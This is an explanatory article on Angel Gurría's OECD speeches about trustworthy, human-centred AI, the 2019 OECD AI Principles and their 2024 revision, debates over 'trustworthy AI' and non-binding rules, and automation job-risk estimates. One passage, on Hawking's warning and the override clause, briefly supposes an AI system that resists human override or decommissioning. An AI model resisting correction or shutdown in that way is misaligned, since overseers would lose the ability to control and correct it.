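# Angel Gurría's speeches on trustworthy, human-centred AI and the future of work, 2017–2021

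## Who was Angel Gurría speaking for, and when did he speak about AI?

Angel Gurría was Secretary-General of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) from 2006 until June 2021. He was Mexico's foreign minister and finance minister in the 1990s, according to his speaker's biography for the OECD's *International conference on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills*. From 2017 he spoke regularly about automation and then about artificial intelligence (AI), while the OECD drafted, adopted and promoted the first AI standard agreed between governments.

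The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies, with 36 members in May 2019 and 38 today. Governments use it to compare policies, gather evidence and agree on common standards. Its governing body, the Council, is made up of the member states and can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. In the background notes to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment that adhering governments are expected to do their best to carry out.

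The Secretary-General heads the OECD's staff. He can bring ministers and experts together, publish analysis and press proposals on governments, but he cannot legislate. The Council adopted the AI standard on a proposal from the committee that handles digital policy, and the only task it gave the Secretary-General in the text was to help disseminate it. The reports he launched did not necessarily represent governments' views either. The OECD (2019) stated in its highlights of that year's *Employment Outlook*, its annual report on labour markets, that the work is published under the Secretary-General's responsibility and that its opinions are not necessarily the official views of member countries.

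Until spring 2019, Gurría was speaking for the OECD's staff when he described what AI policy should look like, and hoping that governments would follow. After 22 May 2019, he could point to a text that 42 governments had backed.

### From automation to AI, 2017–2018

Gurría spoke about jobs before he spoke about AI. On 18 May 2017 he addressed the labour ministers of the G20, the forum of the largest rich and emerging economies. In the extract in the OECD's list of speeches, he said that automation put 9% of jobs in OECD countries at risk, that another 25% faced significant change, and that the danger was larger in emerging economies. The extract does not mention AI.

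Seven weeks later, on 8 July, he addressed the G20's heads of state and government in Hamburg, in a session on digitalisation, women's empowerment and employment. In *G20 Summit*, Gurría (2017) discussed online platforms, connected devices, broadband and the effect of social networks on girls, but never named AI. He asked for "new collective approaches" to cross-border data, privacy, cyber security and technical standards, which is roughly the request he would later make about AI.

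OECD staff had already held a forum on AI in 2016, and they held a larger conference in Paris on 26 and 27 October 2017. The conference summary, *AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies*, reports broad agreement among speakers that AI was developing fast enough to need national and international policy frameworks, with safeguards to keep it "human-centric", meaning that it should benefit people broadly.

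Gurría took up that vocabulary at Harvard on 25 April 2018, when he received the first "World Leader in AI World Society" prize from the Boston Global Forum, a policy group, and its partner, the Michael Dukakis Institute. The organisers' transcript, in Boston Global Forum's *World Leader in AIWS Award 2018* (2018), is the earliest of these texts devoted entirely to AI. He told an audience of ministers and professors that the OECD was leading an international effort to discuss guidelines for AI and planned to open an "observatory" on AI policy early in 2019.

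Gurría was slightly ahead of the formal process. The OECD's digital policy committee agreed only in May 2018 to form an expert group to work out what the principles might contain. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, and it met four times between September 2018 and February 2019.

On 29 May 2018, opening the OECD's annual public forum in Paris, Gurría again listed AI as one of several "offspring" of digitalisation, alongside social networks and big data. In *OECD Forum 2018*, Gurría (2018) also gave new figures showing 14% of jobs at high risk of automation and 32% facing substantial disruption. He repeated both figures for the rest of his term.

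### The year of the Principles, 2019

Most of the record dates from 2019. On 11 February, at the World Government Summit in Dubai, a yearly gathering of ministers and officials, Gurría answered questions from the CNN presenter Becky Anderson about the economy in an age of new technology. He asked how countries could equip people for the change, and how they could protect the vulnerable without the state turning into "a great provider of assistance".

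The two accounts of this session quote Gurría differently. The organisers' release, World Government Summit's *133 million new jobs may emerge in shake-up between humans and machines* (2019), has him referring to the half of the workforce "that will be affected", while Arab News (2019) has "that will be displaced". The first is a much milder forecast and is closer to the OECD's own numbers. The organisers also credited the OECD with a forecast of 133 million new jobs and 75 million displaced ones by 2022, but this appears to be the World Economic Forum's forecast, and attributing it to Gurría would require better evidence.

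Two weeks later, on 25 February, he spoke at the Mobile World Congress, the phone industry's trade fair in Barcelona, and said economies should become "less artificial and more intelligent". Gurría (2019) announced that the expert group had agreed on a set of proposed values and policies "just a few days ago, in Dubai", and he hoped for intergovernmental guidelines by the middle of the year. The observatory was still planned, but he no longer gave a date for it. He gave a second speech at the fair that day, on digital investment in Latin America. The OECD's list of speeches for those weeks includes that speech but omits the one on AI, so the list is incomplete.

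On 4 March he repeated the slogan in Paris at a conference on principles for AI held by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Digital Watch's *Principles for AI* (2019) reports that he listed the values the experts had been working from (human-centric values, fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability) and argued that no single group could make AI systems transparent and accountable on its own. Governments adopted those values eleven weeks later. Speech Technology's *Participants at Global UNESCO Conference on Artificial Intelligence Urge Rights-based Governance* reports a clear consensus at the conference for human-centred governance of AI.

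A week later he opened the OECD's own summit on digital policy, where AI was a minor topic. In his prepared remarks of 11 March, Gurría (2019) mentioned it as something in a smartphone that can detect health problems. The decisive meeting that month was on 14 and 15 March, when the digital policy committee approved the draft Recommendation in a special session.

Gurría returned to the subject of jobs on 25 April, when he launched the *Employment Outlook* in Berlin with the German labour minister, Hubertus Heil, according to iMOVE's *Rapid action needed for people to meet challenges of changing world*. The labour ministry's invitation (BMAS, 2019) gives the ministry's own building as the venue. iMOVE quotes Gurría as saying that the report "does not envisage a jobless future", though it did foresee major challenges. BSS/AFP's *Rich nations must help workers adapt to automation* (2019) reports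 a darker warning, that poor preparation for the digital age was a social and political time bomb, but that phrase is the reporter's paraphrase. Gurría's considered wording is in the text he signed in the report itself, which ends on collective bargaining and on policies to seize the opportunities and limit the risks.

On 22 May 2019, at the Council's annual meeting of ministers in Paris, the OECD's 36 members and six other countries (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania) signed up to what are now called the OECD AI Principles. They consist of five principles for AI systems and five recommendations to governments. A photograph in National Observer's *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (2019) shows Gurría presenting them alongside Peter Pellegrini, then prime minister of Slovakia. In the OECD's (2019) release that day, he predicted that they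 would be "a global reference point for trustworthy AI". CSISAC, the body through which civil society groups advise the OECD, reports in *AI Artificial Intelligence OECD Announces AI Principles* (2019) that he also quoted the computing pioneer Alan Turing on how people can see only a short distance ahead.

The Recommendation has changed since Gurría launched it. The Council rewrote its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the wider text in May 2024, partly to deal with generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

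The G20 version followed within weeks. Its trade and digital economy ministers met in Japan on 8 and 9 June and set out G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD's, as reported in Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* (2019). This gave the principles much broader support, since the G20 includes China, India and Russia, none of which had signed in Paris. The leaders took up the principles at their Osaka summit on 28 and 29 June. Gurría spoke during their talks on the digital economy, and the OECD (2019) quoted him afterwards: "You are affirming that the AI we want is centred on people."

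In Osaka, the G20 leaders said that they "welcome" the principles, a cooler verb than the OECD's usual "endorsed". Their declaration, which "The World and Japan" Database (2019) reproduces, also commits them to a human-centred approach and describes the principles as non-binding. In *Setting course for a human-centred AI*, an editorial from that autumn, Gurría (2019) wrote that the leaders endorsed the principles in July, which gets the month wrong as well. The same issue of the magazine, OECD Observer (2019), correctly puts the summit in June.

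That editorial is a shortened version of his last big AI speech of the year, a keynote on "AI for Sustainable Development" on 9 September. London Business School's development institute hosted it at the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, according to the Wheeler Institute's *AI for Sustainable Development* (2019). He now included environmental uses of AI, cutting waste and helping to track discarded electronics, and called trust the "one critical ingredient" in realising its potential. London Business School's *AI: ethics must be the starting point* quotes him calling for "inclusive human progress" in the speech. He then added, "I stress the word inclusive", but the editorial keeps only the original phrase, without that emphasis.

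### Institutions and last speeches, 2020–2021

The observatory that Gurría had promised at Harvard for early 2019 opened on 27 February 2020, about a year late. *A platform to share and shape AI policies* describes an online collection of national AI policies, data and guidance, which the OECD built with the European Commission and others to help governments put the Principles into practice. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a separate grouping of countries with its secretariat at the OECD, began work in June 2020. The two combined in July 2024, and by the OECD's count the resulting partnership has had 46 member countries since February 2026.

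In July 2020 Gurría spoke to the G20's digital economy ministers, under Saudi Arabia's presidency. He now addressed the pandemic too, urging governments to use digital technology to rebuild and improve their economies. He also reminded the ministers that they had endorsed the AI principles a year earlier. *OECD's Gurria Underscores AI Fairness at G-20 Meeting* (Rotenberg, 2020) quotes his remarks. Marc Rotenberg was not a neutral reporter, since he had led a privacy group that took part in developing the OECD's Principles, but the quoted words fit the ministers' declaration of 22 July, which made trustworthy AI its first numbered heading (G20, 2020).

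His last listed appearance on the subject was on 1 February 2021, at the OECD's first conference on AI in work, innovation, productivity and skills. The OECD's list shows that he delivered remarks but does not include them. The archive of the *2021 International Conference on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity, and Skills* (2021) lists him as one of five speakers in a 50-minute opening session and includes a video of it.

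Gurría handed over to his successor, the Australian Mathias Cormann, on 1 June 2021. In *Handover Remarks by Angel Gurría*, Gurría (2021) said that two events had defined his time in office, the financial crisis and the pandemic, and he added climate change as a third. He mentioned digitalisation once, in a list of trends still to deal with, and did not mention AI. He had often spoken about AI, but as one of dozens of subjects. In the three days after the Dubai interview, the OECD lists him as speaking on garment supply chains and to a network of parliamentarians.

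### What kind of text each speech left

| Date | Audience | Form of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2017 | G20 labour ministers | Short extract |
| 8 July 2017 | G20 leaders, Hamburg | Full script |
| 25 April 2018 | Award ceremony, Harvard | Organisers' transcript |
| 29 May 2018 | OECD Forum, Paris | Full script |
| 11 February 2019 | World Government Summit, Dubai | Quotations from an interview on stage |
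| 25 February 2019 | Mobile World Congress, Barcelona | Full script |
| 4 March 2019 | UNESCO conference, Paris | Short extract; summary by others |
| 11 March 2019 | OECD digital summit, Paris | Full script |
| 25 April 2019 | *Employment Outlook* launch, Berlin | Press quotations; signed text in the report |
| 22 May 2019 | OECD ministers, Paris | Quotations in releases |
| 28–29 June 2019 | G20 leaders, Osaka | Quotation in an OECD release |
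| 9 September 2019 | London Business School | Signed editorial; host's quotations |
| July 2020 | G20 digital ministers | Quotations by an advocate |
| 1 February 2021 | OECD conference on AI and work | Entry in a list; video of the session |

The four scripts are labelled "as prepared for delivery", so they show what Gurría meant to say, and he may have departed from them when he spoke. The quotations in releases are limited in a different way, because a press office or a host picked them. The OECD directed readers to full online versions of the May 2019 Paris speech and the London keynote, and the release and the editorial are edited selections from those.

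## What did Gurría mean by trustworthy, human-centred AI, and why did he want common rules?

Gurría made much the same argument about AI at Harvard, in Barcelona and in London. He argued that AI can make economies more productive and help with problems in health, science and the environment, but that people will adopt it only if they trust it. They will trust it only if they are protected from the harms they fear, so governments have to make sure that they are. He never set out all of these steps in one place, so this summary combines the speeches with a foreword he signed in 2019.

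Gurría described mostly practical benefits. He told the Barcelona audience that AI was helping people predict and decide better, whether on a shop floor or in an operating room, and that yearly investment in AI start-ups had grown twentyfold since 2011, to 16 billion dollars in 2017. In the London editorial, he said AI was also helping farmers, and he credited a Welsh laboratory robot named Adam with finding a compound against drug-resistant malaria. In fact, Adam worked on yeast genes, and its successor, Eve, did the malaria work.

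Gurría did not define "human-centred" or "trustworthy" precisely, and he usually used them as a pair. Roughly, "human-centred" describes what AI is for and "trustworthy" describes how it should behave. The slogan "less artificial and more intelligent" adds little to either term. In Barcelona he said it meant putting human beings, inclusion and well-being at the heart of AI. The most concrete thing he added was a quotation from the researcher Kate Crawford, who argues that AI will reflect its creators' values, so it matters who designs it and who sits on company boards.

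### Safeguards, trust and adoption

Gurría argued that safeguards make people trust AI and that people who trust AI will use it. Either claim could be true without the other.

He came closest to stating that trust depends on safeguards when he launched the Principles in May 2019. The OECD release quotes him as saying that AI "puts the onus on governments" to make sure that systems obey the law and respect shared values, "so people can trust that their safety and privacy will be paramount". The claim that use depends on trust underlies his remark in London, where he called trust the "one critical ingredient". It also appears in his foreword to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, a 2019 survey of the field, where he wrote of policies that foster "trust in and adoption of AI". Governments accepted this reasoning too, and in the preamble to the Recommendation, as the OECD (2024)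 now publishes it, they call the trustworthiness of AI systems "a key factor" in how widely people adopt them.

That preamble slides from trust, an attitude people have, to trustworthiness, a property of the thing they are judging. A system often has one without the other. Safeguards do not reassure people who have not heard of them or do not expect a regulator to enforce them, while many people will trust a fluent system that has barely been tested.

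The link between trust and adoption is weakest in the cases that worried Gurría most. When a bank uses AI to assess loans, the bank decides whether to adopt it, so the applicant who bears the risk may distrust the system completely without slowing its spread. The same goes for job candidates and defendants. If safeguards for these people are worth having, it must be because they are owed fair treatment, whatever the effect on adoption. Gurría made that argument too, but he often presented protection as a condition for reaping AI's benefits.

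He cited no survey or study for either claim. In his London editorial, he wrote that only 11% of small firms analysed big data, and used the figure to argue that AI needed further investment alongside it. The obstacle for those firms may have been a lack of money or skills rather than a lack of trust.

Later figures count against the strongest version of the argument, that adoption has to wait for trust. In Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026), the transcript of a speech in New Delhi, Gurría's successor describes adoption as accelerating and reports that AI incidents and hazards covered by the media rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025. People and firms evidently kept adopting AI while the monthly count more than tripled. Neither trend measures trust, though, and the count partly reflects how much journalists write about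 AI. More trust could still have brought more use.

### The harms he named, and how the Principles answer them

Gurría was most specific about discrimination. In Barcelona he warned that AI could codify biases that already exist offline, including those about gender and race, and lead to "automatised discrimination" in hiring, loan approvals and criminal justice. For example, a system that learns from a company's past hiring decisions can learn the prejudices of the people who made them. He also warned that privacy and security risks grow with the amount of data collected.

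At Harvard he had mentioned liability, safety, transparency and accountability in passing, according to the Boston Global Forum's transcript. The foreword added market concentration, inequality, climate change and the digital divide in one sentence. Job losses were another source of anxiety in nearly every speech.

The table matches these harms to the Principles in their current wording.

| Harm | Where Gurría raised it | What the Principles ask for |
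|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | Barcelona, London, foreword | Fairness and non-discrimination; under transparency, information that lets people challenge an output |
| Loss of privacy | Harvard, Barcelona, foreword | Respect for privacy and data protection, as part of human rights |
| Unclear liability | Harvard | Accountability, with records of data, processes and decisions |
| Unsafe autonomous systems | Barcelona | Robustness, security and safety, including under foreseeable misuse |
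| Inequality and environmental damage | Foreword | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |
| Market concentration | Foreword | No principle for AI systems; governments should encourage competition |

The principles address bias and privacy well, but liability and market concentration less well. Under the accountability principle, "AI actors", the organisations and people who play an active part in a system's life, are accountable for its proper functioning. The principle does not settle whether the carmaker, the owner or the software supplier pays when a driverless car injures someone. Governments committed to very little on market concentration. Competition is mentioned in the preamble and in a clause about reviewing regulation, but none of the five principles limits how large a company can become.

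### The warning he quoted and did not develop

Gurría ended the Harvard speech with a warning from Stephen Hawking, who had died a few weeks earlier, that AI would be "the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity". Hawking had worried publicly that people might lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Gurría took from Hawking the point that it was worth "getting it right", and went straight on to the OECD's plans for international cooperation.

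He did not return to loss of control as a policy problem in Barcelona, in the London editorial or in the foreword. He came nearest with the phrase "the safety of autonomous systems", which he left unexplained. Others around him were raising the subject. In IT Edge News' *UNESCO Conference on Artificial Intelligence urges human-centred governance of AI*, an account of the Paris conference where he spoke in March 2019, the mathematician and French legislator Cédric Villani talks of the need to preserve human sovereignty in the face of algorithms. Gurría did not ask governments for anything specific to deal with the risk, though none of this shows what he privately believed about it.

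The Council moved slightly in that direction after he left. In 2019 it had defined an AI system as working towards "human-defined objectives". In November 2023 it replaced this phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives", which allows for systems whose goals nobody wrote down. In May 2024 it added to the safety principle that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour".

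That clause is the closest the Principles come to addressing the problem of control. It depends on the override working, but includes no way to check this for a system that resisted. Most of the other 2024 changes concern more familiar problems. The Council added references to deliberate misuse and to misinformation amplified by AI. It also moved privacy into the title of the second principle, which Digital Watch lists in its 2019 form as "human-centred values and fairness".

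### Why the rules should cross borders

Gurría called for cooperation in the foreword because, he wrote, no country or actor "has all the answers". He asked for aligned technical standards and codes of conduct, so that engineers in different countries would test their systems against the same criteria. He also wanted laws to be "inter-operable", meaning that they could differ between countries as long as a company could comply with several of them without building a new product for each.

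The Barcelona speech shows why common rules seemed urgent in early 2019. China and France were working on strategic plans, Japan had set up a council, the United States had just issued an executive order and the United Arab Emirates had created a ministry. Google, Telefónica and the engineers' association IEEE had put forward their own proposals. Gurría wanted the OECD to help countries "define the rules of the game" before these efforts became incompatible.

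His stated reason does not quite support this conclusion. If nobody has all the answers, countries have good reason to compare notes, but also to try different rules and see which work. Agreeing early could mean agreeing on a mistake. The Recommendation partly avoids this problem because it sets broad aims, leaves the methods open, and encourages governments to test AI systems in controlled settings before wider use. The observatory that Gurría repeatedly promised was meant to collect the results. A stronger argument for common rules, which Gurría only hinted at, is that AI products cross borders easily, so one country's lax rules cause problems for its neighbours.

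Gurría adapted his argument to his audience. At UNESCO he stressed urgency, telling delegates that "we have to get this right" because AI was producing anxiety as well as optimism. In Osaka he told G20 leaders that the digital revolution required common policies (OECD, 2019), and he linked the AI principles to Japan's initiative to let data flow across borders "with trust".

When the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence began work in June 2020, Gurría applied his argument about trust to the pandemic, saying that AI could help in responding to Covid-19 "provided it is developed and used with trust, transparency and accountability". The OECD (2020) lists 14 countries and the European Union as the partnership's founders. Its working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation were meant to close the gap between theory and practice through research and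 pilot projects. A month later, Gurría made the same argument about trust to an online meeting of the G20's digital ministers. Rotenberg quotes him as saying that AI's full potential was "still to come" and that reaching it would take human-centred, trustworthy AI with "appropriate safeguards".

In Osaka, Gurría congratulated the G20 leaders, including those of China and Russia, on affirming AI that respects "ethical and democratic values". Governments that disagree about democracy can all sign such a statement only if it leaves room for very different interpretations.

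### Is "trustworthy AI" a confusion?

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, sat on the 52-member group that wrote the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and attacked them as soon as they appeared in April 2019. In extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also calls the guidelines "deliberately vague" and complains that they ignore long-term risks. He was criticising the EU's text, but the criticism also applies to the OECD, because it adopted the same phrase six weeks later and mentioned the EU guidelines approvingly in its launch release.

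Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces the charge to a distinction that many philosophers draw between trust and reliance. A driver relies on a bridge, but if it collapses it has not betrayed her, because it never had any goodwill or commitment towards her. On this view AI is like the bridge, and the philosopher Mark Ryan has proposed talking about "reliable AI" instead. The wording matters because people who get used to calling a system trustworthy may start to hold the system responsible when it does harm, and the company that built it may welcome that.

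Freiman reports that defenders of the term consider this account of trust too narrow, since people also trust guide dogs, prostheses and institutions. Other philosophers, including some critics of the term, keep the narrow account and treat talk of trusting a technology as shorthand for trusting the people and institutions behind it. The OECD's text holds up fairly well on this reading. The Council addresses its accountability principle to AI actors, not to machines, and Gurría's own sentence from May 2019 asks people to trust that their safety and privacy will come first, which governments and companies can deliver or fail to deliver. Metzinger's objection is fair as a criticism of the label, but much weaker as a criticism of what the label covers.

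He also argued that robust, reliable AI would make an untrustworthy government or company more effective at behaving badly. A face-recognition system can pass every technical test and still serve a police state. The Principles address this only by asking whoever runs the system to respect human rights, and untrustworthy operators are the least likely to comply.

The criticism that the principles are vague is also partly fair. Three of the five, on rights, transparency and accountability, are qualified by "the context" and the state of the art. Explanations of how a system reached a decision are required only "where feasible and useful", so a company that explains nothing could claim to comply. But a more exact text would have attracted fewer signatories and might have become outdated quickly, given how much the Council had to rewrite after only five years. The transparency principle now specifies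 what people should learn, including the data, factors and logic behind a decision.

Metzinger never wanted Europe to drop the project. Even in 2019 he considered the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. When Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine for academics, asked him whether insisting on ethical standards was the wrong course, he replied that Europe's basic idea was exactly right. He argued that Europe had already lost to the United States and China in parts of the technology race, and that ethically trustworthy products might give it something distinctive to sell. This is close to the OECD preamble, where governments hope to turn trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter". The argument is surprising coming from him, since in 2019 he had dismissed trustworthy AI as a story about developing future markets.

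### Can principles restrain anyone if they are not binding?

Gurría may have heard this objection at the UNESCO conference. Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond, a senior United Nations official on the same programme, told delegates that governments were turning to non-binding agreements as cooperation gave way to competition. "We cannot rely on everyone to be good," he said. He expected a free market to produce useful applications but also to erode privacy and widen inequality.

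Marc Rotenberg, a privacy advocate who had taken part in the OECD's work, gave the usual reply in July 2020 that OECD principles are not binding but have influenced national laws and international agreements. The OECD had made the same case when it launched the AI Principles, citing its 1980 Privacy Guidelines, which it said underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. But Rotenberg did not think non-binding principles were enough. According to CSISAC, he had called in 2019 for democracies to set "red lines" for certain uses of AI. Neither the 2019 nor the 2024 version of the Principles contains any.

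As evidence of the Principles' influence, the OECD's introductory page, *AI principles*, cites more than 1,000 policy initiatives in over 70 jurisdictions that "follow" them, as reported by governments by May 2023. This is weak evidence, because a policy can be consistent with the Principles without having been influenced by them. Several countries had AI strategies before the Principles existed, as Gurría's own list in Barcelona shows.

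The definition of an AI system is better evidence. The EU's AI Act, a binding law in force since August 2024, uses nearly the same definition that the OECD Council adopted in November 2023. In both, a system has "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infers" its outputs from the input it receives. The EU was still negotiating the Act when the Council adopted its definition, so the OECD and the EU may each have borrowed wording from the other. Either way, companies and regulators in many countries now start from a shared definition of what the rules cover, which is a good part of what Gurría meant by laws that work together.

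But a shared definition determines only what a law covers, and legislators still have to decide what it forbids. European legislators wrote the Act's bans and fines, which have no counterpart in the Principles. So Rotenberg was right about influence, and Hochschild was right that nobody is restrained until a legislature acts. The Principles remain a non-binding commitment in countries where no legislature has acted.

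Cormann has responded mainly by measuring how well governments keep it. In New Delhi on 20 February 2026 he presented a new index of countries' progress in carrying out the Recommendation, a common format for reporting AI incidents, and guidance for companies on checking their AI for risks. He described the OECD's aim as policies that are "pro-innovation, pro-adoption, and pro-safety". He still linked safety to adoption, saying that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, needed better security, privacy and accuracy "to support further adoption". But he linked these improvements directly to wider use, whereas Gurría had treated trust as the critical step between them.

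The older version still appears in the declaration that the summit issued the day after Cormann spoke, which 86 countries signed, including the United States and China. As quoted in TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026), it describes trustworthy AI as "foundational to building trust and maximising societal and economic benefits", language Gurría could have used in 2019. The declaration is not binding and contains no concrete commitments.

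## How many jobs did Gurría say automation threatened, and have the figures held up?

Between May 2017 and May 2018, the share of jobs Gurría described as threatened rose from 9% to 14%, and the share he described as changing rose from 25% to 32%. The combined share rose from about a third to almost half.

Gurría's figures changed because the OECD had replaced one study with another. The labour market had not changed nearly that much. Both studies used the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which tests adults' skills and asks what tasks they do at work. The interviews took place in 2012 and 2015, before Gurría quoted either pair of figures.

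Both studies were also OECD working papers, which present preliminary research and which the OECD asks readers not to report as its official view. Gurría dropped that qualification in the preface he signed to the OECD's 2019 *Employment Outlook*, which introduces the 14% figure with the words "We estimate that".

### How 47% became 9%, and then 14%

All these figures go back to a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford. They asked machine-learning experts which of 70 occupations computers could take over completely, then trained a statistical model on the answers to estimate the probability that each of about 700 US occupations could be automated. The probability was lower the more an occupation depended on "bottlenecks", abilities that machines lacked at the time, such as persuading people or working with one's fingers. Frey and Osborne counted occupations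 above 70% as high risk, and 47% of American employment fell into that group.

Their method gives everyone in an occupation the same score. Other researchers applied the American scores to other countries and got 35% for Finland and 59% for Germany. The two results differ only because the countries have different mixes of occupations. The researchers had to assume that, say, a Finnish bookkeeper does the same tasks as an American one.

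*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) started from Frey and Osborne's approach but used the tasks that individual workers reported in the Survey of Adult Skills. Many people in occupations classed as high-risk spent part of their time on tasks that are hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face. The estimated share of US jobs at high risk fell from 47% to 9%. The average across 21 countries, which is the figure Gurría gave in 2017, was also 9%, ranging from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria. His additional 25% appears to refer to jobs in the next band down, with a 50% to 70% probability of automation.

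Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, also scored individual jobs, but they tried to stay closer to what the experts had said in 2013. In conference slides on the work, Quintini (2019) sets out the steps:

1. They began with the Canadian part of the survey, which let them use very detailed occupation codes, and found the occupations that the experts had labelled.
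2. They looked for survey questions that matched the original bottlenecks: dexterity and work in cramped spaces; originality and fine arts; and social abilities such as negotiating, persuading and caring for people.
3. They estimated how the experts' labels related to these tasks among Canadian workers.
4. They applied the resulting formula to workers in the other countries.

The OECD estimated that 14% of jobs across 32 countries were at high risk of automation, or more than 66 million workers according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). Another 32% had a 50% to 70% chance of being automated. The high-risk share ran from 6% in Norway to 33% in Slovakia, as reported in MIT's *OECD estimates 14% of jobs at high risk of automation*. Slovakia's larger manufacturing sector probably explains only a small part of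 this gap, because Quintini attributes about 70% of the differences between countries to people doing different tasks within the same industry and only 30% to the mix of industries.

The move from 9% to 14% reflects finer occupational categories, a different choice of tasks and more countries. Both studies relied on the same experts' 2013 judgments of what machines could do, so the higher figure contains no new information about the technology. If those experts were wrong about which abilities were safe from automation, better survey data could not correct the mistake. Quintini also warns that the method may overestimate the risk at the low end.

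### What a score of 0.72 means

A hypothetical warehouse packer whose job scores 0.72 would be above the 70% line, so the job would count as "high risk" and be part of the 14%. An office clerk whose job scores 0.55 would be between 50% and 70%, so that job would be at "risk of significant change" and part of the 32%.

The score is the model's estimate of how likely a job with those tasks is to be automatable. By that estimate, about 72 in 100 jobs like the packer's are automatable, and about 55 in 100 like the clerk's. Gurría and the OECD usually said that the first group of jobs would disappear and the second would change. But the scores differ only in degree, and jobs at 0.69 and 0.71 are practically identical even though they fall on opposite sides of the cutoff between the two groups. The prediction may be a reasonable guess about jobs with more or fewer bottleneck tasks, but the scores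 don't establish it.

Neither number is the probability that the packer or the clerk will be dismissed. Arntz and colleagues give three reasons why automatable jobs often survive or other jobs make up for them. Firms adopt technology slowly, for economic, legal and social reasons, so the warehouse may keep the packer because a robot costs more than his wages. Workers can switch tasks, so he may handle returns and damaged goods while a machine packs. Automation can also create demand for labour elsewhere, for instance if cheaper delivery brings in more orders. They concluded that automation was unlikely to destroy large numbers of jobs, though workers with few qualifications would bear most of the burden of adjusting.

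### What Gurría made of the numbers

Gurría chose his words most carefully in the text he signed and least carefully on stage. The Dubai quotation below is from Gulf News' *In shake-up between humans and machines, 133 million new jobs may emerge* (2019).

| Occasion | Figures | Period | His description |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 leaders, July 2017 | 9% and 25% | 15–20 years | "could be automated"; "significantly disrupted" |
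| Dubai, February 2019 | "up to half of all people" | None quoted | "displaced or affected by technology" |
| Barcelona, February 2019 | 14% and 32% | 10–20 years | "This is half the labour force!" |
| Preface, April 2019 | 14% and 32% | 15–20 years | "could disappear"; "likely to change radically" |

Rounding 46% up to half does little harm, but adding the two groups together and describing the total with the more frightening word, "displaced", is a bigger problem. Only the 14% could plausibly count as displaced, which is less than a third of the "half" he mentioned in Dubai. "Displaced or affected" is literally defensible, but the audience had no way of knowing that most of these people were in the "affected" group. A chart in a later text by Broecke, an OECD economist, is similarly headed "Automation is likely to affect 50% of jobs on average". The OECD (2018) used a more sober heading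 for the policy brief it issued with the new figures, writing that "only one in seven jobs" might be lost.

The period determines when anyone can check the forecast. In 2013, Frey and Osborne had 10 to 20 years in mind, which means some time between 2023 and 2033. Gurría said 15 to 20 years in 2017 and again in 2019, which moved the deadline to between 2034 and 2039, even though the experts' judgements were from 2013.

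He also wrote in the preface that middle-skilled jobs were "increasingly exposed". This claim doesn't come from the study behind the 14%. Quintini's slides show no sign of a higher risk for middle-skilled workers, and the risk falls steadily as skills, education and hourly pay rise. Gurría was probably thinking of separate evidence that the middle of the labour market had been shrinking for decades while jobs grew at the top and bottom. Both findings could be true, since one is about the past and the other about the future, but he put them in consecutive sentences without distinguishing between them.

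His statement in Berlin that the OECD did not foresee a jobless future was the closest to the research. In the future of work chapter of its report that year, the OECD judged high technological unemployment unlikely but warned that inequality between workers could grow. Tech Monitor reported another of the report's qualifications, that a job which could be automated might not be, because automation may be too expensive or raise legal and ethical problems. Gurría's "half" and his "no jobless future" are compatible, but readers need to know what the "half" consists of to see why.

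### What happened to the risky jobs by 2019

Employment grew more slowly in the occupations with the highest 2018 scores, as it should have if the scores were any good. Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, followed 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. They found that employment grew by 6% in the riskier occupations and by 18% in the less risky ones, with no net loss of jobs in any country.

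According to the OECD's (2021) short brief on the study, countries with more high-risk jobs did not have slower employment growth, and neither did countries that installed more robots. Clerical support workers, craft workers and a few other high-risk groups did lose jobs. But food preparation assistants, who had the highest risk of all 38 occupations, had the second-fastest employment growth, after computing professionals.

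The brief calls the risk estimates good predictors of employment growth. That is fair for the ranking of occupations, but the ranking was fairly easy to get right. Manual work had been declining for decades in countries such as Germany and Britain, so almost any list that put manual jobs near the top would have done reasonably well. The study also can't show whether the 14% figure was correct, because an occupation can grow slowly for reasons other than automation, such as production moving abroad or fewer people wanting the job.

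The employment rate of workers with little education kept pace with that of other groups, largely because their share of the working-age population fell by four percentage points. Those who remained became more concentrated in the riskiest occupations. Gurría's worry about low-skilled workers was therefore reasonable in 2019, even though most of the jobs he had described as threatened were still there.

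### The OECD's new estimate in 2023

The OECD replaced the 14% figure in its 2023 *Employment Outlook*, two years after Gurría left. The new estimate put 27% of employment in the occupations at highest risk of automation, including by AI. The method had changed again, so the higher figure does not show that the danger had doubled.

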